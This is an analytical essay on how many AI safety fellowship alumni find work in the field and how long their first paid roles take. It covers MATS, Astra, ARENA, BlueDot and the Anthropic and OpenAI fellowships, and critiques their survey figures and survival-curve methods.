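MATS ran a voluntary survey in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. They came from every cohort up to summer 2025 and its extension, with most from the 2024 and 2025 cohorts. MATS did not publish a response rate with the results, but it counted 446 fellows a few months later, so the rate was about 28% if it had asked everyone.

According to the write-up, one of the unsigned 2026 analyses used in the account of MATS's selection, between 50% and 80% or more of respondents, depending on the cohort, work at an AI safety nonprofit or company. That range is hard to reconcile with the write-up's table, which covers the 106 respondents from cohort 4.0 (summer 2023) onward.

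| Latest cohort | Respondents | At an AI safety organization | At a frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, summer 2023 | 10 | 90% | 80% |
| 5.0, winter 2023–24 | 6 | 83% | 50% |
| 6.0, summer 2024 | 11 | 100% | 91% |
| 7.1, winter 2025 extension | 20 | 90% | 70% |
| 8.0, summer 2025 | 15 | 100% | 87% |
| 8.1, summer 2025 extension | 18 | 94% | 100% |
| All nine groups | 106 | 95% | 81% |

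The bottom row is the total after converting each percentage to a number of people, including three groups that the table above leaves out. It shows 101 people at AI safety organizations and 86 at frontier companies. With only 106 respondents, at least 81 would have to be at both. No cohort is below 83% in the first employment column, but the summary gives 50% as the low end of the range.

The 81% figure for frontier companies isn't believable, even allowing for some overlap because an analyst could classify Anthropic as both a safety organization and a frontier company. The clearest problem is the summer 2025 extension group. The table puts all 18 of them at a frontier company, but their extension started only after the August 2025 symposium, so a survey that closed by the end of September would have reached them a few weeks into a MATS stipend. Perhaps some of them had a mentor at a frontier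 company. Missing data can't explain the high figures either, because a blank answer counts as a "no" according to the technical notes, which would make the figures too low. Most likely, something went wrong when the analyst turned employers' names into yes-or-no columns, and the employment figures in the table are not usable.

The funding column looks more plausible. About 46% of the 106 had received funding after MATS, including 18 of the 20 people from the two oldest cohorts and their extension, and 7 of the 33 from summer 2025, as one would expect if people win grants gradually. This also suggests that grants are an ordinary part of an early career in alignment, and that leaving them out of a count will therefore make it much lower.

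Even the summary range leaves the share of graduates working in AI safety very uncertain. If 80% of the 123 respondents worked at safety organizations, that would be 98 people. The other 323 of the 446 alumni did not respond, so the true share could be anything from 22% to 94%, a wider range than the 2024 survey allows. A third of the respondents in the table came from the summer 2025 cohort and were hardly alumni yet.

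### Clay's 600 profiles

Clay collected 647 profiles of current and former fellows instead of asking alumni. They came from nine programs that he thought could lead directly to a job. About a third had done MATS, and the next largest groups were from GovAI (118), the Cambridge fellowship ERA (84), and Pivotal (67). He found that around 80% of alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits.

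Using LinkedIn profiles gets around alumni's reluctance to answer surveys, but it leaves out anyone who doesn't list their fellowship there. The dataset's 218 MATS profiles cover about half of the 446 fellows MATS had counted by early 2026. Someone who went back to an ordinary software job has less reason to list three months of alignment research than someone who stayed in the field, so the missing fellows have probably left the field more often than those in the dataset. If the profiles cover half of all alumni and 80% of the people profiled are in the field, the true share is between 40% and 90%.

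Clay's figures also use the loosest definition of working in AI safety. He used AI tools to extract the data, then decided for himself whether each person worked in the field. When a reader surprised by the high number asked for his definition, he said he had no formal one and was "eyeballing it a bit". He describes the figures as directional and expects them to be roughly right.

Clay's 80% also covers more than technical research. Nearly a third of the entries in his table belong to GovAI, Talos, Tarbell and IAPS, which train people mainly for policy work or, in Tarbell's case, journalism. A journalist who covers AI risk might count as working in AI safety under his approach, and perhaps should. Fellows still in a program might also count, as might some of the one in nine who went on to another fellowship. These cases don't help estimate a graduate's chances of getting a research job.

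Clay told the surprised reader that MATS's own analysis had found a very similar proportion, but he agreed that it would be surprising if all nine programs kept as many people in the field as MATS. Żurek has the same doubt in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. She thinks the real share across these programs is unlikely to be much above 80% and might be lower for several reasons, especially for short or remote programs and those that admit people with little commitment to the field. MATS is prestigious and chooses from thousands of applicants, so its results are a poor guide to those of a typical program.

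Another reader asked how many fellows worked at the companies building the most capable models, and in what roles. Clay estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, excluding those explicitly on safety teams. He gave no breakdown by company or role.

The 4.5% could include people in security, policy or operations, so it is not the share who moved into capabilities work. It could also include safety researchers whose profiles don't name their team, since companies such as Anthropic give many researchers the title "Member of Technical Staff" whatever they work on. It is therefore not directly comparable with the 1.4% from the 2024 MATS survey, where respondents classified their own work. Both figures suggest that few visible alumni leave safety for other work at these companies, but fellows who have done so may be among the least likely to answer a safety program's survey or mention the fellowship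 publicly.

### Astra's first cohort

Constellation reports that over 80% of the fellows in its first Astra cohort have full-time AI safety roles, and names Redwood Research, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and two government institutes among the employers. This claim is more specific than the others because it refers to full-time roles in organizations, which seems to exclude part-time projects and people researching alone on a grant. It also covers a whole cohort, and a program with one small cohort can find out where everyone went without a survey.

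Constellation does not give the size of that cohort, when it ran or the date of the count. The claim appeared alongside recruitment for the cohort that began in January 2026, with applications open from late August 2025, so the count presumably dates from 2025 or earlier. In a small cohort, each person changes the percentage a lot. In a group of 20, "over 80%" would mean at least 17 people, and counting two of those 17 differently would lower the share to 75%.

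Research jobs are again only part of the total. Astra has a strategy and governance stream as well as an empirical one. One of the alumni Constellation quotes joined METR's policy team immediately after the fellowship. Two others co-founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, with the mentor they met through Astra. These are successes for a program that wants to bring people into the field, but we can't infer from them how many empirical fellows got research posts.

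Astra's results may not carry over to other programs or to its own later cohorts. Constellation expects many fellows to join the organizations that take part in Astra, so a host can use the fellowship as a long job trial. A program whose mentors have no vacancies couldn't offer the same route to a job, however good its training. Constellation also looks for applicants who want to move into a full-time safety role or start an organization, which affects the results.

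### Why the figures cluster near 80%

| Figure | Who was counted | What counted | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78%, MATS survey | 72 of about 157 alumni | Job, internship or independent research in alignment | Early to mid 2024 |
| 50–80% or more, MATS survey | 123 alumni, probably of about 446 | Work at an AI safety nonprofit or company | Third quarter of 2025 |
| About 80%, MATS recruitment post | Alumni, possibly only those before 2025 | Working "directly in AI safety/security" | Not given |
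| 75%, MATS home page | Alumni, from 631 participants | Working in alignment, transparency and security | Not given |
| About 80%, Clay | 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine programs | Clay's own judgment | Not given |
| Over 80%, Constellation | Astra's first cohort | Full-time AI safety roles | Not given |

The agreement among these six figures is weaker evidence than it appears, because four of them are about MATS and a third of Clay's profiles are also of MATS alumni. The sources also tend to overstate the share who work in AI safety. Alumni choose whether to answer a survey and whether to list a fellowship, and those who stayed in the field have more reason to do both. The sources also define AI safety work broadly. Excluding independent research from the 2024 survey lowers its result from 78% to 49%.

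Surveying graduates at different times after they finish is harder to correct for, because it can bias a figure either way. In the 2024 survey, alumni of the oldest cohort were about two years past the program, while those from summer 2023 had finished less than a year before. A combined figure understates how many recent graduates will eventually find work and overstates how many older ones found it quickly. Surveying everyone the same number of months after they finish would solve this, as MATS did with 18 fellows from its spring 2024 extension.

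A reasonable estimate is that 57% to 78% of MATS alumni up to 2023 were doing some kind of alignment work in 2024, depending on how much less likely non-respondents were to be in the field. Under the same assumptions, 35% to 49% had alignment jobs or internships. Because that range includes interns and MATS is one of the most selective programs, the share of all fellowship graduates who held a lasting salaried research job was probably well under half.

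## How long after a program does the first paid role come?

No technical AI safety program appears to publish a median time to first paid role. The best evidence is a small MATS survey from December 2024, about eleven months after the fellows started the program. Of the 18 who answered, 11 were working full-time on AI safety, but no more than 5 had a salaried job of any kind. Most other programs either survey participants on the last day, when few have had time to find work, or publish the share of graduates in the field without giving a date for the figure.

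### Eleven months after the start of MATS

The fellows were in the winter 2023–24 cohort and stayed on for its extension, which ran from April 1 to July 25, 2024. Fifty fellows applied for the extension and MATS accepted 36. In early December, MATS followed up with a survey and interviews, and 18 took part.

Eleven of the 18 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work, and three (17%) were doing none. MATS's summary also breaks the group down by position. The headcounts and the last row are calculated from the summary's percentages.

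| Position in December 2024 | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% | 6 |
| PhD | 22% | 4 |
| No employment yet | 17% | 3 |
| Technical safety organization | 6% | 1 |
| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 6% | 1 |
| Not accounted for | about 17% | 3 |

Further on, MATS puts the share at established organizations at about 17%, or three people instead of one. Both figures can be right if two of the three employers were not technical safety organizations. MATS mentions one fellow who took a technical role outside safety at a frontier AI company, which would explain one of the two. The categories add up to 18 with three people at established organizations and one who co-founded Decode Research.

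MATS is also inconsistent about the interval, mostly saying the follow-up took place about five months after the extension but in one passage saying three. July 25 to early December is a little over four months, and the interval was shorter for any fellows who used the option to start the extension late.

MATS counts any paid position as employment, including one in academia or in another program that provides an income. The 17% without such a position therefore excludes people living on grants or PhD funding. Under the strict definition of a paid role, at most five respondents had a salary, since six were independent researchers, four were PhD students and three had no position. One of those five worked outside AI safety. At least six of the 11 people who worked full-time on AI safety therefore had no salaried job.

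The ten-week main program came before the extension, so the fellows started no later than January 22, 2024. By early December, they were roughly eleven months past the start of the main program and more than eight months past its end. Neel Nanda's fellows had done a month of remote training first, so they were about a year past the start of their training.

### How much 18 answers can tell us

If the 18 were a random sample of similar fellows, the 95% interval for the share without employment after the extension would be about 6% to 39%, so unemployment could be rare or could affect two fellows in five. The interval for the share working full-time on AI safety, which was 61% in this group, would be 39% to 80%. Both intervals use Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples.

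Only 18 of the 36 fellows took part, so they were not a random sample. The share of the whole group without employment was between 8% (3 of 36), if all of the other 18 had positions, and 58% (21 of 36), if none did. MATS says the results matched what its staff had heard in informal conversations with alumni, which makes 58% unlikely, though staff probably hear more from alumni who keep in touch.

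The survey is more useful for putting a lower limit on the typical time to a salaried job. If half of the 36 extension fellows had one by December, then so did at least 13 of the 18 who didn't reply (72%), compared with at most 5 of the 18 who did (28%). People with new jobs may be too busy for surveys, but a gap that large is hard to believe. So more than half of the fellows probably hadn't had a salaried job by eleven months after starting MATS. Some of them, such as the PhD students, weren't looking for one.

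This group may have taken longer to find paid roles than the rest of the cohort. Of the 63 MATS fellows that winter, 13 apparently never applied for the extension. Someone with a job offer in March had little reason to apply, so the follow-up could have missed the fellows who found jobs fastest. It also left out the 14 fellows whom MATS turned down for the extension, who may have had a harder time finding work than those it accepted.

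### Plans and outcomes

According to MATS, most of the fellows had hoped to join a frontier AI company and several had tried, but it found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. The one person known to have joined such a company was not working on safety, and at least one person who had aimed for a frontier company was unemployed. Two people entered or continued a PhD as they had intended, and one got a job at a safety organization, which they thought probably would not have happened without MATS.

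Mentors had been more optimistic in the spring. MATS reports in its retrospective on the main program that mentors thought 41% of the 56 fellows they evaluated could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team. If the 18 respondents were typical, about seven of them were in that group. Mentors may have overrated their fellows, but they were judging ability, and a capable fellow may not have applied or may have found no opening. Four months is also not long for a company to advertise a post, interview and hire.

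At the end of the extension, 16 fellows answered questions about their plans, and their median certainty was 6.5 out of 10. Most worried about competition for a small number of jobs and about their technical readiness, since the top companies asked for three to five years of engineering experience. Between 30% and 50% mentioned visas or locations, and a similar share mentioned unstable funding. A few wondered whether to wait for a particular opening at a frontier company or to do MATS again.

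The publication calendar may have slowed them down too. At the end of the main program, more than 60% of the cohort saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field. Fellows who wanted to present at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had to submit by May 22, and NeurIPS normally announces its decisions in late September. Fellows whose papers were accepted would have had about ten weeks to use them in job applications before the December survey, while the rest would have had to submit to another conference.

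MATS called the three unemployed alumni a partial failure of its process for helping people move on from the program. It thought some had no backup when their main plan fell through, some lacked the technical skills or research experience they needed, and the move from supervised research to industry was hard. It proposed regular career coaching during the extension and earlier attention to fellows at risk. These changes came after the cohort had left, so later fellows may have done better.

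The paths of two alumni from earlier cohorts suggest that even a successful move can be slow. One, who answered the MATS alumni survey in the first half of 2024, was due to pause a PhD and join an alignment team at Anthropic that June. The survey covered cohorts up to summer 2023, so this person's main program had ended at least nine months before the job began. Another described their path in the comments on Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. After leaving a job, they spent four months on the camp and learning new skills, then did MATS and its extension. They had since done about a year of independent research and had funding for another eight and a half months. By the strict definition, they had gone at least 16 months without a paid role, though they may not have wanted one.

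### Two years after an introductory course

A follow-up of BlueDot's 2022 alignment course covers a longer period and a much larger group, whose members were earlier in their careers. The organizers offered places to 342 of 450 applicants. Résumés and stated plans suggested that only 18 of the 342 (5%) were already working on AI safety. In early 2024, about two years later, staff looked up every participant online and sent alumni a survey. They found 123 people (36%) working roughly full-time on AI safety. If all 18 were still in the field, 105 of the other 324 (about a third) had moved into it.

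Looking everyone up avoids the main weakness of the MATS follow-up. People who ignored the survey still counted among the 342, and those with no visible safety work online counted as not doing any. The 36% figure is therefore more likely to underestimate than overestimate the share working in the field. But the organizers counted any kind of AI safety work, paid or unpaid, so the share with paid research jobs must have been lower, perhaps much lower.

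The figure also describes a single point in time. A participant who found work in the spring of 2022 and one who started in December 2023 count the same, so it doesn't show whether most of the 105 moved within six months or took nearly two years. Eighty-five of them had said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for getting there, so their career change began some time before the course did. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career.

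About one in three people in the 2022 group was working on AI safety after two years, much less than the 80% that the full-time fellowships advertise. But three quarters of the applicants to the course got a place, and many of them were presumably only curious. The course also lasted a few weeks part-time, and participants could not leave it with a paper or a reference from a research mentor. For someone newly interested in the field, the 2022 group is probably a closer comparison than a MATS cohort.

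### What ARENA finds on the last day

ARENA publishes career data more regularly than any other program, but it collects the data on the final day of a five-week bootcamp. These are the results from its last three rounds.

| Last day of the program | Participants | Confirmed full-time safety posts | In a hiring process | Applying or planning to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 3, 2025 | 27 | 4 | At least 2 | 23 |
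| February 6, 2026 | 29 | None reported | 4 | 24 |
| June 26, 2026 | 26 | 6 | 6 | 13 |

The columns overlap in the first row, because one of the four people with an offer was still applying elsewhere.

Ten of the 82 participants had confirmed posts that would start or continue within four months. ARENA acknowledges that the six in June 2026 had their offers before the bootcamp began, so the rise from zero in February doesn't mean that the June cohort found jobs faster. Eight of the June participants had come from AI safety work or another fellowship. ARENA doesn't say when the four in October 2025 received their offers, but it counted people who would "continue" in work they already had. Perhaps none of the ten found a job through the bootcamp.

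In the last-day surveys, about 60 of the 82 people were applying for safety jobs or planned to, and at least 12 were in a hiring process. ARENA credits three of those processes to the bootcamp or to the London office where it takes place. After the February round, ARENA described the job market in technical AI safety as "highly competitive". After the June round, it expected to learn more about its effect as applicants heard back from employers. Contacting the same 82 people six months later would provide most of that information, but no such follow-up appears to be public.

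### Shares without dates

LASR Labs says that 90% of its alumni "have gone on to work in AI safety/security", but it doesn't say how long they took. The figure could include both someone who started a job the following week and someone who took two years. The closest LASR Labs comes to giving a timescale is recommending the program to people who want to join a technical safety team within a year. Constellation gives a figure of over 80% for Astra's first cohort, also without a timescale.

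SPAR reports that past participants have secured part-time and full-time roles but doesn't say how many. Pivotal lists employers for its 129 alumni, but the list includes Anthropic's fellowship, another temporary position, and some alumni have started PhDs. Pivotal also offers extensions of up to six months and accepted about 90% of the applicants for them in its last cohort. A nine-week fellowship can therefore last about eight months, and Pivotal would still be funding many of the fellows surveyed a few months after the main program.

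ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists 27 of more than 200 fellows, with an organization for each. The list isn't always current. It places Claire Dennis at GovAI, but according to her profile on the same page, she has moved to Microsoft after a period as a research scholar at GovAI. She was an ERA fellow in 2023, and the page gives no dates for her later jobs.

An average time to first paid role would mean little for fellows who already had positions. PIBBSS, which brings researchers from fields such as biology and mathematics into AI safety, usually takes people with a PhD or more. One of the 12 participants in its 2024 fellowship was already an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, and another received a postdoc offer as a direct result of the program. PIBBSS reports these as individual cases and gives no overall rate, which is reasonable for a group of 12.

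Some fellows do a second program before or during their job search. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay found that 20% of ERA alumni, 15% of Pivotal alumni and 7% of MATS alumni had done another fellowship afterwards. Clay thought this inefficient, but one reader disagreed, suggesting that some people might need two fellowships to make the transition.

Second fellowships also distort measures of how long graduates take to find a job after a program ends. Suppose someone does ERA in the summer and MATS the following winter, then takes a job a month after MATS ends. MATS could report a time of one month, while ERA would have to either report more than half a year for the same job or count the person as placed when MATS began. The later program looks faster partly because its figure leaves out the time since the earlier program ended.

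### Why people still searching must stay in the count

Measuring the wait only for people who found jobs makes it look shorter than it is. Suppose ten fellows finish a program. Five find salaried research jobs, after 2, 4, 5, 8 and 12 months. The other five are still looking when the program last hears from them, at 6, 9, 14, 18 and 18 months. The median wait for the five with jobs is 5 months. A new fellow who reads that figure will expect a job within half a year of finishing, although seven of the ten were still looking after 5 months.

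Leaving out the five fellows who haven't found jobs discards the fact that they searched for 6 to 18 months without success. Waiting until everyone has a job isn't practical either, since some never will. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they solve it with a survival curve. Here, the curve shows the share of fellows still without a job over time.

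The Kaplan–Meier method is the usual way to draw the curve, which starts at 100% and falls each time someone finds a job. If n people are still searching and in contact just before that moment, and d of them get jobs then, the share still searching is multiplied by (1 − d/n).

| Month | Searching and in contact (n) | New jobs (d) | Share still without a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
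| 4 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | 58% |
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 44% |

After month 5, seven people are still searching. The program loses contact with one of them at 6 months, so six are left when the next person finds a job in month 8, and the estimated share still searching falls to 70% × 5/6 = 58%. It loses contact with another at 9 months, so four are left when the next person finds a job in month 12, and the share falls to 58% × 3/4 = 44%. This is the first time the curve drops below half, so the median time is 12 months instead of 5.

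The calculation includes each person for as long as the program has information about them. The fellow last heard from at 6 months counts for months 1 to 6 and then drops out, without counting as a success or a failure. Dividing the five jobs by ten people would give 50% with a job by month 12, while the curve gives 56%. The 50% figure is lower because it treats the two fellows who had gone silent by then as still looking, though they might have found jobs.

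That correction works only if people who stop replying are otherwise like those who keep replying. If a fellow stops because she has given up and gone back to her old profession, the curve makes the program look faster than it is. Arb Research's study of AI Safety Camp shows how much nonresponse can matter. Four of the 24 people who answered its survey (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If none of the nonrespondents would have said so, the figure is 4 of 249 (1.6%). Arb Research also checked the publication records of 101 participants, which did not require them to answer, and found eight (8%) who had plausibly changed course after the camp. These figures are about career changes, not job dates, but looking people up would also help with missing job dates.

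Four of the 18 MATS respondents were doing PhDs, and it would be odd to treat them as people who might find a job next month. Programs can account for fellows who choose something other than a salaried job by reporting the share with each outcome. If the fellow last heard from at 9 months had started a PhD then, the result after 18 months would be 53% in salaried jobs, 12% in a PhD and 35% still looking. A program could also add categories for founding an organization or leaving the field, so readers could see how many people took each route and how quickly.

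Measuring the time to a first paid role would not take much new data. MATS had answers from 123 alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and could have plotted a curve of these times by also asking for the month and year of their first salaried research job. Because those alumni came from many cohorts, the curve would have covered several years. Public profiles also usually show when each job started, and Clay says his 647 profiles could be used to find the share of alumni still in the field after one, two and three years. He considers the steps fairly straightforward, but no results appear to have been published yet.

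### A fixed date, as business schools use

A simpler approach is to survey everyone at the same interval after graduation. MIT Sloan reports in its *2025–2026 MBA Employment Report* that 91.0% of job seekers in its class of 2025 had received an offer within three months of graduating, and 94.1% had by the time it published the report. The three-month figure is better for comparing classes because the later one depends on the publication date.

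"Job seekers" leaves out some of the class, presumably including the 11% of graduates who started businesses and those who returned to the employers that had sponsored them. Excluding them is sensible if the school discloses it, but the same choice has a large effect in AI safety, where many more people are on unusual paths.

The share of MATS extension fellows in salaried jobs depends heavily on who is counted. If three of the 18 respondents were at established organizations and one was in industry, four (22%) had salaried jobs working for someone else. Excluding the four PhD students and the founder, as a business school might, raises the share to 4 of 13, or 31%. Excluding the six independent researchers as well raises it to 4 of 7, or 57%. Which of these is fairer depends on whether the independent researchers wanted to be independent. MATS wrote that some alumni were continuing independent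 research while they looked for permanent positions.

The gap between 91% and either of these figures is weak evidence about the quality of the programs. MIT Sloan counts offers in any industry and lists more than 270 employers. Business students also start looking for jobs long before they graduate, and recruiters visit the school. A MATS fellow who wants a safety research job has far fewer employers to choose from and is usually trying to finish a paper.

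Three months would also be too early for MATS, because most of a cohort would still be on the extension. Twenty-four months after the main program would be better, since even a fellow who took a full twelve-month extension would have had nearly a year to look for work. Publishing the 12-month figure too would show how many had found a job sooner.

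## Do fellowships run by AI companies lead to jobs faster?

Company fellowships probably do lead to jobs faster for the minority of fellows whom the company hires. Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined it full-time to work on AI safety. Someone who applied by the October 18, 2026 deadline for the January cohort and joined Anthropic straight after the four-month program would have a salaried job about seven months after the deadline. But Anthropic hasn't published how long its hires waited, and OpenAI's first fellowship doesn't end until February 2027.

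### How the Anthropic program has changed

Anthropic launched its fellowship program in December 2024 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, aimed mainly at mid-career technical professionals. According to the launch announcement, the company had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year, and several of its staff had started as collaborators. The fellowship added a formal application process to this route into the company.

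The length of Anthropic's fellowship has changed twice. The second cohort, which began in October 2025, was offered about two months, with up to four more if the collaboration was going well. The 2026 cohorts run for four months, with a possible extension. Anthropic starts several cohorts a year.

| | Pilot, from March 2025 | 2026 cohorts |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 6 months | 4 months |
| Stipend | $2,100 a week | $3,850 a week |
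| Budget for computing and other research costs | About $10,000 a month per fellow | About $15,000 a month per fellow |
| Subject | AI safety | Five tracks, including AI safety |

Jeff Rumage calculates in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (2026) that the current stipend totals a little more than $65,000 over four months. That is about $16,700 a month, more than twice the MATS stipend, though MATS also covers housing and meals. But fellows are not employees, so under the strict definition they don't have a paid role until someone hires them.

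The program has also grown well beyond the pilot. More than 200 people had taken part by autumn 2026, fewer than 50 of them in the first two cohorts.

Not all of these fellows work on safety. The five tracks cover AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. In a July 2026 posting, Anthropic calls some fellows' projects "capabilities-focused", presumably those in the systems and reinforcement learning tracks. It asks applicants which track they prefer but considers them for all five by default. An applicant who wants to do alignment research should check which track an offer is for, because a job that follows from the reinforcement learning track might not be a safety job.

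Anthropic has since added fixed-term programs for people further along in their careers. The Anthropic Residency, which took applications until November 22, 2026, is for professors, technical founders and senior engineers. It lasts six weeks to six months and pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. The four-month fellowship in its *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* posting pays $100,000 to $167,000 to researchers in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. Neither is a route for a typical newcomer to technical research, and both are too new to have outcomes.

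### How many fellows Anthropic hires

Four versions of the hiring figure have appeared within about a year.

| Date | Share of fellows | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 40% | Joined Anthropic full-time |
| January 2026 | Over 40% | Received a full-time offer |
| June–July 2026 | 25–50%, in previous cohorts | Received a full-time offer |
| Autumn 2026 | Over 35% | Joined Anthropic full-time to work on AI safety |

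The first figure comes second-hand, from Blockchain News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program*. The others are Anthropic's own.

Some people turn down job offers, so a fellowship's offer rate can be higher than its joining rate. If a cohort has 32 fellows, Anthropic makes offers to 16, and four of those choose a nonprofit or a PhD instead, the offer rate is 50% and the joining rate is 37.5%. A recruitment post could accurately report either one. The offer rate is more useful to a newcomer wondering whether they could get a job at Anthropic, and the joining rate to a funder who wants to know where researchers end up.

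The 40% figure first refers to people who joined Anthropic and, a few weeks later, to people who received an offer from it. Both can be right only if nearly everyone with an offer accepted it.

That early figure is based on very few people. The 40% probably describes mostly the pilot, because the second cohort had started only in October and many of its fellows could expect to continue into the spring. In a group of 10 to 15, "over 40%" means five to seven people.

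Chance could easily explain the apparent decline from 40% to a range of 25% to 50%. If Anthropic's long-run hiring rate were 40%, the rate for a cohort of 32 would fall between about 23% and 57% in 95% of cases. The autumn figure of over 35% is a better guide because it combines past cohorts, and it suggests that the hiring rate held up fairly well while the program grew several times over. If all 200 fellows belonged to past cohorts, at least 70 would have joined the company. The true number is probably lower, since some fellows were still in the program.

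Anthropic's placement figure is one of the clearest in the field. It covers full-time safety work at a named employer, and it doesn't depend on alumni survey responses because Anthropic knows whom it has hired. Like the other programs' figures, though, it isn't limited to hires made within a set period.

At most 28% of the MATS extension fellows surveyed in December 2024 had a salaried job with any employer, about eleven months after they started. Anthropic alone hired a larger share of its own fellows. The comparison is rough, because the MATS group is small and came earlier, and some of Anthropic's hires may have taken longer than eleven months. But most of Anthropic's fellows started in 2026, so many of those hired must have joined within months of finishing, unless they came overwhelmingly from the first two cohorts.

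Anthropic says it has also "supported many more fellows to work full-time on safety at other organizations", but doesn't say how many or name their employers. The fellows it didn't hire, up to 65%, could include people who joined METR or Redwood Research, returned to a PhD, are still looking for work or left the field. Over 65% of all fellows have published work from the fellowship, so many of those Anthropic doesn't hire have work to show other employers.

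### Why hiring can be quick

Anthropic sees a fellow's research for four months before deciding whether to hire them, whereas a company hiring a stranger has to rely on a résumé, a few interviews and perhaps a work test. Mentors see how fellows choose questions, what they do when an experiment fails, and whether their code can be trusted. The fellowship is in effect a long job trial. This was nearly explicit in the second cohort, where fellows stayed past the first two months only if their work was going well.

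Applicants to Anthropic's fellowship go through part of the hiring process before it starts, including reference checks, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. In its January 2026 posting, Anthropic looked for people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic". Some potential mentors also run teams that could hire a fellow, including Ethan Perez, who leads the Alignment Science team, and Sara Price, who leads Alignment Training. An Anthropic fellow may therefore only have to persuade their own mentor's team, while a fellow from an independent program may have to persuade an employer who has never seen their work.

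The organizations that host Astra fellows can use the fellowship in the same way, but an Astra fellow has more than one possible employer, while an Anthropic fellow who doesn't get an offer has to start a job search.

Joining a fellowship is a risk for someone who leaves a permanent engineering job, because the stipend lasts four months and Anthropic states in its postings that it does not guarantee full-time offers.

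### Who can use this route

Very few applicants get into the Anthropic Fellowship. Virginia Tech's *ECE Ph.D. student awarded prestigious Anthropic Fellowship* reports that the second cohort had 32 places for 2,000 applicants. A May 2026 guide, the *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, puts applications at more than 2,000 and the acceptance rate at 1.6% at most, less than a third of the MATS rate for summer 2026. Anthropic doesn't require a PhD, machine-learning experience or published papers, and as at other programs, strong candidates have better odds than the average applicant. The number of places has risen a lot since the second cohort, but no comparable figures for later cohorts appear to be public.

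If Anthropic hired fellows from the second cohort at the overall rate, 1,000 applications would have led to 16 fellowships and about six jobs at Anthropic. For most applicants, the small chance of being accepted matters more than how quickly the fellowship leads to a job.

Others are ineligible because fellows must be in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada and have the right to work there. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows. It does sponsor them for employees, though not for every role or candidate. A researcher in India might therefore qualify for sponsorship as an employee but not be able to do the fellowship that would lead to the job. MATS does offer visa sponsorship, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026).

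Fellows in London or Canada can face a second delay. Most full-time research roles at Anthropic require moving to San Francisco, so fellows who get an offer at the end of the fellowship may have to apply for a visa and move abroad before starting work.

### OpenAI and other companies

The OpenAI Safety Fellowship runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Applications closed on May 3, and OpenAI promised decisions by July 25. The program ends about nine months after the application deadline, two months longer than for Anthropic's January cohort.

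OpenAI gives its fellows a monthly stipend, computing support and a mentor, and expects a substantial piece of research such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Fellows can work remotely or from Constellation's offices in Berkeley, where Anthropic's fellows also have a workspace. They receive credits for OpenAI's public models but no access to its internal systems. Lacking internal access doesn't rule out being hired, since Anthropic's fellows also work mainly with public models and tools.

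OpenAI announced the fellowship without mentioning jobs at the company afterwards. It said the program was for "external researchers" and would help develop the next generation of talent. Some mentors may well want to hire their fellows, but nothing published gives applicants reason to expect it. The pilot is a little over halfway through, so it has no outcomes yet.

The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after a *New Yorker* investigation reported that the company had dissolved its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams, which worked on the risks of future, more capable systems. OpenAI still employs safety researchers, but a fellowship works as a job trial only if teams have vacancies when it ends, and outsiders can't tell how many there will be in February.

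The *Roadmap* guide lists only these two safety fellowships run by companies building frontier models. Google DeepMind's researchers also mentor newcomers, but through outside programs such as SPAR. Those programs give the researchers the same chance to watch someone work without the company running its own fellowship.

### Does a job at an AI company count as success?

Some people who worry about AI risk think that working for these companies makes the problem worse. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern deep learning, made this case in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on October 8, 2026. He argued that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that the companies have given it too low a priority. He also rejected the idea that any one company or country must get to the most powerful systems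 first because others would handle them worse.

Bengio has a stake in the question because he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, in 2025, and the letter is partly an appeal for staff. He also acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public.

Some of the people who run these trials have left too. Joe Benton, a potential mentor in Anthropic's July 2026 posting, had left its safety team by September and was about to join METR, as he explained in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He believes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that the public can't see enough of what happens inside them. He wrote that former colleagues stay because they fear less conscientious people would replace them.

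Others have moved in the opposite direction. Joe Carlsmith led research at Open Philanthropy on the stakes of advanced AI, including how badly it could go. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character.

The strongest argument for working inside an AI company is that research can reach a deployed model directly. One Anthropic fellow developed a method that needs only a handful of example attacks to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). Anthropic says the method became a key part of the safeguards on its more dangerous models. A nonprofit researcher with the same idea would have had to persuade a company to adopt it.

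Bengio's supporters could reply that better safeguards also let a company release a more powerful model sooner. The fellow's method may have sped up the race if Anthropic would otherwise have delayed the release, but it made people safer if Anthropic would otherwise have released the model with weaker protection. Outsiders rarely know which Anthropic would have done.

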